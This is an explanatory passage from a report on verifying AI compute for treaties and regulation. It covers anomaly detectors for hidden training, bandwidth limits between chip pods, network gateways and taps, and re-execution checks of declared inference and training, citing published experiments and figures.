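Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, a statistical model that scores how unusual a reading is, only to recordings of this declared work. Kimpson used further recordings of text generation and idling to set the score above which a reading counted as suspicious. The monitor examined five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive readings were suspicious.

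The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although 47 began while an earlier alarm was still active. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

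Kimpson also fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to examples from the same GPU. It detected all 188 episodes too, but raised three alarms while the GPU was generating text. The check for undeclared work therefore does not have a clear lead in detection. Its main advantage is that it needs no examples of training or of disguises:

| | Classifier | Check for undeclared work |
| --- | --- | --- |
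| Examples it needs | Training, other work and preferably some disguises | Only the declared work |
| What an alarm means | The work looks like training | The work does not look like anything declared |
| Harmless work that nobody declared | Normally passes | Raises an alarm |
| What a new disguise has to do | Look unlike known training | Look like the declared work |
| Main weakness | Work missing from its examples | A faulty or dishonest reference recording |

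When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the check signaled an alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier never did. Whether such alarms are a fault depends on the rule being enforced. A cloud provider with thousands of customers can hardly list everything they might run, so a classifier probably suits it better. A treaty could require a site that serves a few models to declare all of its work, and any departure from that declaration would then justify questions.

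An alarm from the check is still only grounds for further inquiry. The check also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### Why the reference recording has to be honest

The check treats whatever is in its reference recordings as normal. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's own chips, while the operator controls what the chips run. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the check may later accept training as normal, without raising any alarm that could reveal the problem.

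Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Kimpson tried leaving idling and prompt reading out of the reference. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which makes it useless, but the verifier would notice. In another version, the recordings that defined normal work contained neither activity, but the recordings that set the alarm threshold included idling. Idling scored so high that it pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier could mistake it for a working monitor that had found nothing.

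Running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it can expose such a failure. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But some corrupted monitors would pass this test, because ordinary training is easy to recognise and hidden training can be much closer to the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble what the verifier is worried about. The verifier should also be present when the reference is recorded, and should repeat the recording on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of normal text generation on other days.

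It is unclear how much work this would take at a real site. Kimpson declared three activities of one model, but a large service may run many models under changing load, and each software update might require new recordings.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden training is rare. Suppose a verifier takes one 30-second reading from each of 10,000 chips, all of them doing innocent work, and that the errors are independent. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, the verifier should expect

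10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 false alarms.

Suppose 100 of the chips are secretly training a model. The classifier flags about 99 of them, but also about 303 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms are false even though it classifies 97% of the chips correctly. If the verifier takes readings all day, innocent work on 10,000 chips sets off about 880,000 false alarms, far more than anyone could investigate.

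Repeated readings help distinguish sustained forbidden training from random errors. If the verifier acts only when a chip fails three readings in a row, and the errors are still independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. Among 10,000 chips not running forbidden training, the expected number of false alarms drops from 306 to about 0.3. The verifier would still catch about 97% of the chips that were training throughout.

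In reality, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier often flags a chip by mistake because the chip is running something that resembles training, and the chip is probably still running it 30 seconds later. In the extreme case, 306 of the 10,000 chips run a harmless job that the classifier flags every time, so further readings never clear them. For example, Kimpson found that a classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, including the disguised ones, mistook every reading of declared prompt processing for training. Errors can also be correlated between chips, since a site may run the same model on thousands of them and a single software update could cause errors on them all.

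Missed detections can be correlated too. In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from all five-minute windows in a day. Their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% of training runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the extra detections came early, and nearly all of the undetected runs were so similar to permitted work that this test would not catch them however long it continued.

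More readings of the same kind are therefore less useful than different evidence, such as readings from another sensor, another day or a fresh sample of chips. The verifier can also choose how sensitive to make the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that does not want to bother its customers.

### From one GPU to a data centre

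All of these experiments were small compared with frontier training, for which a leading developer may use 100,000 chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, as did Kimpson, whose model had 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one server and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Training may be easier to detect at larger scale. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that was spread over several GPUs, partly because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern. The rhythmic variation in power draw also grows with the number of chips working together. On a single A100, it was only a few watts out of about 370. But a large site runs many jobs at once, and putting a probe on every GPU would be a major installation. All the measurements come from Nvidia GPUs, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on Google's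 TPUs or chips from AMD and Huawei.

The chip's own readings also need protection. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot tamper with them. They write that this would require the monitor to get the readings from a source the operator cannot alter, the chip to sign them in a way that prevents anyone from replaying old ones, and secure boot to ensure that the monitoring software is the approved version. This last requirement raises the same problems of trust as attestation. Chip readings could be useful fairly soon to cloud providers, which control the hosts, but a verifier facing a hostile owner would probably need an external probe and regular access to the building.

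### Work that is both or neither

Even a perfect detector would leave some cases unresolved, because developers increasingly use inference to improve their models.

Reinforcement learning is the most important example. In each step, the model writes many answers to a set of problems, a scoring system rates them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this differs from pretraining, where most of the compute goes into forward and backward passes over fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the model changes with every update, so it has to keep writing new answers. Several studies have measured how much time this takes:

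- For a model with 7 billion parameters, *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that generating text took 58.0–71.4% of the time in each of the first 20 steps, with an average of 64.3%.
- For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found a share of at least 50% once each batch was large enough.
- With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the share can reach 70%, according to *SortedRL* (2026), which expects it to rise further as models learn to work as agents.

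These figures are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is probably smaller. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP if the developer trains once on every token. Generation takes so long because the chip is often idle while data arrives from memory. Most of such a run would therefore count as inference in a ledger kept in chip-hours but as training in one kept in FLOP.

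A detector that looks at only a few seconds of this work may correctly identify inference but miss the training run. *SortedRL* cites typical generation times of 15 to 20 minutes per step for a model with 32 billion parameters, so the verifier has to observe the chips long enough to see an update. Memory use might offer an earlier clue. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that gradients and optimiser data compete with text generation for the GPU's memory, which would not happen in an ordinary service. But if the developer generates the text on separate chips, those chips never perform an update. They might then differ from a commercial service's chips mainly by repeatedly receiving new weights, which a limit on network bandwidth could make difficult. None of the three classification studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads.

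Fine-tuning is a different problem because it is physically training but often too small to matter to a rule about frontier models, and a classifier does not measure the size of a run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their power-meter method would also detect permitted fine-tuning. Energy readings give only a loose upper limit on the size of such a run, but the number of chips can give a tighter one. Eight H100s running at full speed for a day perform at most 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A verifier could therefore ignore small groups of flagged chips if it had some assurance that the groups were not working together.

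Developers also use models to write training data for other models. The chips that generate this synthetic data only run inference, but the law may treat their work as training. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says developers should count the compute used to generate synthetic data when checking whether a model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, unless the data is public. This includes discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

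The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used for evaluation, because testing a model does not improve it. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that a large batch of tests can make many chips repeat the same steps in unison, which may produce a rhythm similar to training. If a detector kept raising alarms during safety tests, developers would have a reason to run fewer of them.

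| Work | What the chips do | Counts towards the EU's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Update weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning before release | Update weights | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Mostly generate text, then update weights | Yes; the text presumably counts as private synthetic data |
| Generating private synthetic data | Inference | Yes, including discarded data |
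| Generating public synthetic data | Inference | No |
| Evaluation | Inference, sometimes with a rhythm like training | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | Often update weights | No |

The work in the last row may use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research and development compute before the final run, on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats an estimate that OpenAI, too, used most of its research and development compute in 2024 on research and experiments. A detector that found every weight update at such a company would therefore include a lot of work that the EU does not count and miss the synthetic data generation that the EU does count.

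Ansari expects the distinction to become even less reliable as models gain more from extra computation during inference and the two kinds of work become physically more alike. A verifier could ask operators to declare what each inference job is for, then check where its output goes. Answers for customers leave the site, whereas synthetic data and the answers generated during reinforcement learning go back into training.

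## Watching and limiting network traffic

A verifier who wants to know where a job's output goes has to look at network traffic. An AI data centre has one network that joins its chips to each other and another that joins the site to the outside world, including the company's other data centres. The internal network is much faster. According to Scher and Thiergart, a link between chips in the same data centre often exceeds 400 Gbit/s, while Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving text to customers at full capacity would together send out about 320 Gbit/s.

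Large training runs depend on the inside network. Developers usually make many copies of the model, spread each copy over a group of chips and give each group different data. After every step, the groups exchange their gradients and average them, which keeps the copies identical. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly in groups of 128 H100s that exchanged gradients about every six seconds.

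A service needs an outside network connection, but not much bandwidth. Each group of chips answers its own users and doesn't need to share results with other groups. Only prompts and answers have to travel over the connection, and text takes very little data to send.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart want to use this difference to make large training runs impractical, so that nobody has to recognise them. They suggest dividing a site's chips into "pods" of 128, with fast links between the chips in a pod but only a very slow link to everything else.

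The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example shows why this could work. A pod has to send all 140 GB of the model's gradients after every step and receive as much back. Sending it takes about 11 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. But if the pod serves customers and produces 100,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, it needs only

100,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 3.2 Mbit/s.

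At that speed, a single exchange of gradients would take four days. However, the operator would have to format the tokens outside the pod. Cankaya and colleagues point out that chatbot services often send each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise the requirement to 160 Mbit/s.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. A pod training this model has to send 131 GB of gradients per second, about 1.5 million times more than the 85 KB per second needed by a pod that only reads prompts. They then assumed that better training methods would exchange 100 times less data each time, 100 times less often, which would still require 13.1 MB per second. They chose a limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB per second) in each direction, which is enough for the tokens but would slow even the improved training method by a factor of about 100.

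An operator could also divide the model by layers, with each pod holding a few layers and passing intermediate results to the next. This requires less communication, but still more than the limit allows. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods connected this way could train on only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's actual training run.

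The limit has some practical advantages. Inspectors can check cables and switches, and cameras can watch them in between, without anyone seeing the operator's code or data. Most of the equipment exists, and Scher and Thiergart expected the rest to take less than two years to develop. If the rules changed, the operator could simply go back to the old equipment. (This also makes it easy to leave an agreement.)

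There are disadvantages too:

- Loading a model would take far too long, about 75 days for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that allows fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to supervise these openings, since gradients could pass through them as well.
- Pods might be unable to generate images, audio or video, which take up much more space than text.
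- A hidden radio link could defeat the limit, because about 500 Mbit/s, the speed of a 5G phone, may be enough for some distributed training. Each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Scher and Thiergart present 1 Mbit/s as an illustration and not a final figure. They had little public data on how companies run large services, and their allowance for better training methods was a rough estimate.

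### Training methods that communicate less

That allowance is the weak point, because slow links will not prevent training if the chips can train a model while exchanging very little data. Researchers have been working for years on training methods that need less communication, mostly to combine chips in different places or to keep a run going when some of them fail.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. It then sends only the difference between its current weights and those it started from. The sites combine their differences into one update, apply it to the shared model and start the next round. With 100 steps per round, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they communicated after every step. They can also compress what they send, for instance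 by leaving out small changes and adding them to a later round.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method of this kind to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with enough hardware could join, and each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with no more than 20 in any round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached only 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

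The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but was a few points behind on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models also differed in data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the model is well behind today's best.

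For a verifier, the amount of data matters more than the reported connection speed. The compression settings work out to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 2 GB per participant per round. With 20 participants, each would also have to download about 37 GB from the others. The download would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 Mbit/s, not 70 seconds, so the limit probably applied to each chip rather than each participant.

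By these figures, Covenant-72B reduced communication by a factor of roughly 2,200, well within the 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Compared with the 16-bit gradients they assumed, it sent about 73 times less data each time and did so 30 times less often. At 1 Mbit/s, a participant would still need 4.4 hours to upload the 2 GB from 20 minutes of training. That limit would therefore have been a serious obstacle, but a limit of 1 Gbit/s would have made little difference.

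Other recent runs spread out the work in different ways. *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained over 40 days by 330 contributors, most using consumer GPUs and home internet connections. Each contributor held only some of the layers, so nobody had the whole model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, presents a method that divides a run among groups of chips that don't wait for each other. With eight groups, the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training and matched its results for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

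By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, these runs were all small:

| Model | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of the EU's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Google's 5-billion-parameter test model | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Google's main motive was reliability. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method. Large developers may therefore adopt such methods even where they have fast links, so using them, like merging launches, is not in itself a sign of cheating.

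Reinforcement learning can need even less communication, because most of the chips only write answers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The answer-writing machines need new weights regularly, but the weights can be a few updates old. At 1 Mbit/s, sending 140 GB of weights would take 13 days, so the limit would slow training unless the operator used the occasional fast transfers. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limit does not stop chips from generating synthetic data. If most of the compute behind a new model went into such data, slow links would hardly delay it.

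### What remains hard

Low-communication training usually increases the number of chips a run needs, and does not reduce it. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the run's compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run spread over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a conventional one. Google's newer results suggest a smaller penalty for eight groups, at least on benchmarks, but nobody has shown that this holds for thousands of sites or for models near the frontier.

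Finding enough chips is also a problem for volunteers and small companies. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather that much compute this decade. Covenant-72B did not close the gap, since it used about as much compute as the largest earlier internet runs. But the gap may matter less than it seems, because Kaplan's disclosure showed that a model can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

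A state or large company with several data centres already has the chips and doesn't have to rely on home internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training across several clusters "distributed" and training that relies on contributions from a community "decentralised". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. The 12-billion-parameter run across four regions is probably better evidence of what such an operator could do than Covenant-72B. A verifier can't count on distance to keep the operator's sites from working together and would have to limit or inspect the links between them.

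Under a bandwidth limit, each pod can also still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second. One isolated pod would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach the 10^24 in MIRI's treaty proposal. To reach 10^25 in 100 days, an operator would need 23 pods, or about 2,900 chips, that could communicate throughout the run. The limit is therefore quite effective against runs of that size, but newer chips and better algorithms would let a single pod do more. The verifier could respond by making the pods smaller, but only until they became too small to serve large models efficiently.

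For unmonitored clusters, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a limit on total memory, which would make it harder to hold a large model. In Covenant-72B, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Agora avoided this by splitting the layers among participants, but its model was much smaller. Other suggestions are to lower the permitted size of such clusters, to have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, or to have intelligence agencies search for secret runs. The paper accepts that a competent adversary might evade detection by internet providers. The amounts of data also suggest this. A Covenant-72B participant uploaded 2 GB about every 21 minutes, an average of 12 Mbit/s, which would be easy to overlook among a large site's ordinary traffic.

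Decentralised training also has no single place where a regulator could stop it, which Ansari calls the "no off-switch problem". Ansari cites Mueller's more general objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all distributed computing. This is a strong argument against trying to find every small cluster, but it is less convincing for large ones, because a verifier can monitor a few thousand high-end chips in a known building without controlling anyone else's computers. Kryś and colleagues likewise think controls on the chips themselves, such as export controls, remain relevant.

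### A gateway that fingerprints a site's traffic

Instead of slowing the traffic, a verifier could have the operator account for it. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this purpose, to sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A large site would probably need many of these devices. They handle each piece of traffic as follows:

1. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites the parts of a packet's header that the sender can choose freely, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
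2. It computes a hash of the content of one or more packets.
3. It sends the hash, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
4. The operator keeps the content. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it by running the work again. The verifier learns the result but does not see the data.

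The operator can't substitute other data afterwards, because it would produce a different hash.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that no secrets are being sent out with them. When the gateway needs random numbers to overwrite a header, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

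Hashes do not protect very short messages. A language model may have about 200,000 possible tokens, so if the gateway hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash all of them in advance and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or combining many packets in each hash.

They also estimated the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At 200 bytes per token, the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage estimates are deliberately high, and hashing larger blocks and compressing the data could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

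Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, far below the 100 Gbit/s of a typical data-centre link. But stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at high speed, and the team expects that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The gateway is designed only to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, so an operator could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside. If that model later answered customers, its answers should fail the check against the declared model. But some results are valuable even if tiny, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and Cankaya and colleagues don't think any device can stop every bit of data from leaving. They recommend also checking how the chips' time is used.

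Larger leaks are possible because running the same model twice can give slightly different outputs. The later check has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide data. With 200,000 chips generating text at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case at about 40 Mbit/s, enough to remove a 1 TB model in under three days or the 140 GB model in about eight hours. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would largely solve this, and the team cites recent software from the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that this is practical at scale.

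The gateway also needs physical guarding, because it is useless if the site has another connection, such as a hidden radio, or if someone can carry a storage drive out of the building. The design therefore relies on trust in guards and inspections instead of trust in processors. Rival states may find this easier to agree on, but guards and inspections cost money.

### Where to put the taps

The gateway's hashing devices are network taps, which sit on a cable and copy or fingerprint its traffic. A verifier could also put taps on the links between servers to record work in progress. Baker and colleagues include taps between AI chips among their six layers of verification, and Cankaya and colleagues see them as an additional defence against hidden work.

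| | Taps on outside links | Taps between servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they record | Prompts, answers and exchanges with other sites | Gradients and intermediate results |
| What they miss | Work whose results stay inside | Work that fits within one server |
| Amount of data | Up to about 320 Gbit/s for 100,000 chips serving text | Thousands of times more during training |
| Secrets at risk | Customers' data and the model's answers | Details of the model and how the developer trains it |

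Taps on the links between servers would detect hidden training better than taps on a site's external links, because a large run has to send data between servers. Taps on the external links would detect such a run only if it spanned several sites or if someone tried to move the model off-site.

The main difficulty with tapping the links between servers is the amount of data. If 100,000 chips trained in pods of 128 and exchanged gradients at the rate Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama, they would send about 8,800 petabytes a day between pods. That is seven times what Cankaya and colleagues expect an operator to store in a year for the outside links. The taps would therefore have to record samples, or keep hashes of data that the operator could recreate later. Monitoring these links would also take many more taps, and a slow or faulty one could hold up the whole training run.

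The data is also more sensitive. Customers' prompts may be confidential, but gradients and intermediate results can reveal to rivals how a developer builds its models. Sending the verifier only hashes would help protect both kinds of data, but the secure facility that later checks the gradients and intermediate results would have to protect much more valuable secrets.

Interpreting the traffic is another unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on how to show, from the data that chips exchange, that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared. They think some taps could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest would require new hardware next to the chips.

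Taps on the outside links therefore look like the easier place to start, especially at sites that mainly serve customers. A verifier who is more worried about secret training could add taps between a random selection of servers and change the selection from time to time. The operator would not know which links the verifier would record next, and the verifier would have to handle only a small part of the traffic.

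## Checking declared work by running part of it again

A network tap can give a verifier millions of hashes, but the verifier can't learn anything about the underlying work from a hash alone. To check whether an operator's declarations are true, the verifier can rerun a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results. This is called re-execution, and it is practical because a fairly small sample is enough.

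### From a hash to a verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, follows one request to a language model through the whole procedure:

1. A network tap sends the verifier hashes of the request and the answer, much as the gateway would.
2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that lists what each range of hashes contains.
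3. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator had no way to know which ones it would pick.
4. The operator sends the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the software version.
5. Computers in the facility hash the data to confirm that it is what the tap recorded. They then run the model again and compare the output with the recorded one.
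6. They check the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on a list of approved models.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the facility and goes to both sides.

A missing record or a wrong hash counts as a failed check. If the hash is right but the rerun produces a different output, either the declaration was false or something broke, and the verifier has to find out which.

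The facility would contain at least three small computer clusters, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The trusted part of each cluster can be very simple, because it can pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip. The trusted part gives the chip the inputs but not the output that the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer.

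The verifier may not have to repeat a whole calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes in pairs until only one is left. The operator can later reveal a single value and prove that it belongs to the tree without revealing the others. The verifier then tests the calculation at a few random points.

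### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections, but solved for the chance of detection. If a share p of the records is false, and a check always recognises a false record, then n random checks find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of records false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya lists other cases:

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
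| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. A small share of false records can still get through. If every record stands for the same amount of work, 0.1% of a month's records at the example site with 10,000 chips, running at capacity, would represent about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is less than 3% of the strictest threshold mentioned so far, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP.

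Sampling finds false records, but it can't find work that nobody recorded. If a hidden job produces no traffic at a tap, the verifier has no hash to pick, and even checking every record would find nothing wrong. Cankaya and colleagues argue that with enough successful checks, the verifier can be confident that the chips had no time left for hidden work. To conclude this, the verifier also needs the compute ledger, which shows how much chip time the confirmed work should have taken.

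### Why the same calculation can give different numbers

Step 5 relies on an honest rerun giving the same output, but often the output differs because chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Then 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the chip adds 4 + 4 first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

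GPUs split long sums among many circuits, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). The same sum can therefore give slightly different results. Even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model that always chose the most likely token gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

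This variation is mostly not random, though it looks that way. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical numbers, but changing the batch size shifted them by up to about 10^-7 in a 32-bit format and 10^-4 in a 16-bit format.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found much the same for language models. With standard serving software, results matched to the last bit as long as the following were the same:

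- the model of GPU
- the weights, in the number format actually used
- the way the operator split the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and logging it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where the order of addition also varied because the software let parts of the chip add to a shared total as they finished.

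The verifier doesn't need the same hardware for this. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor and tested it on parts of a model with 4 billion parameters. The program matched four types of GPU exactly for one of the two main kinds of layer, and got all 71 million intermediate values right for the other, more complicated kind.

The amount of compute needed seems manageable. If 0.1% of records were false, checking 3,200 requests a day would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. For requests of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, this takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or just over an hour on one H100 at full speed. Three server processors could do the same arithmetic in a day, but it would take at least 30 if they had to imitate a GPU.

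Exact replay gives a simple pass or fail result, with no margin for error in which the operator could hide data. Rounding errors also become useful evidence, because they usually wouldn't match in the replay if the operator had misstated the hardware or batch size. So far, the results cover only inference on Nvidia chips, and the imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models.

### Checks that tolerate small differences

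When exact replay isn't possible, the verifier has to decide how far the rerun's results can differ from the original's. Most work on this question has a commercial purpose, letting customers check that a company hosting an open model runs the version it advertises.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves a fingerprint of the model's last layer every 32 tokens. Each fingerprint contains the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the text through the model again and counts how many of the 128 values have a different magnitude. The work fails the check if more than 38 do. Honest reruns on different GPUs and with different software never produced more than 28 mismatches, whereas secretly altered prompts always produced at least 67. The method also caught every switch to another model and made no errors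 in any test.

Checking took 81 milliseconds, and saving the fingerprints added 0.26 milliseconds per token. A check is much faster than the original work because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on the decentralised training run of that name, says checking is up to 100 times faster. The project used TOPLOC to check answers from untrusted machines, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work.

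Ong and colleagues say that the method may struggle to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations or to detect slight changes to the weights. Karvonen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that such a fingerprint proves the declared model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Their own method closes this gap with a shared seed. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, but the random numbers all follow from a starting value, the seed. If the verifier uses the operator's seed, an honest rerun picks the same token more than 98% of the time. Where the tokens differ, the method scores how far the operator's choice was from the expected one, then averages the scores over many tokens. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values instead. This is how many tokens the methods needed to separate honest from altered set-ups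 almost perfectly, at false-alarm rates of up to 1%:

| Undeclared change | Evidence | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | Text only | 300 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | Internal values | 2 |
| Record of the conversation compressed to 8 bits | Text only | About 1,000–5,000 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | Text only | A few thousand; not reliable for one of three models if the hardware differs |

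The text-only version requires no extra work from the operator, and the verifier can check text roughly three to five times as fast as a model can write it. This is good enough to stop a hosting company from secretly lowering the quality of its service. A treaty would need stricter checks, because a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high across millions of checks and any tolerance leaves some room for hidden data. The verifier would have to combine evidence from many more tokens or require exact replay.

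### Proofs of training and zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier can check training in a similar way. It starts from a saved copy of the weights, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. This is the idea behind "proof-of-learning". Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect this, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as open.

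Training also takes more computing to check, because each sample is larger. Suppose a developer saves a model with 70 billion parameters 10,000 times during a run of 10^25 FLOP. Repeating 300 of the stretches between saves would take 3% of the run's compute, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The saved weights alone would fill 1.4 petabytes. Saving more often would shorten each stretch and reduce the computing needed to repeat it, but would require more storage.

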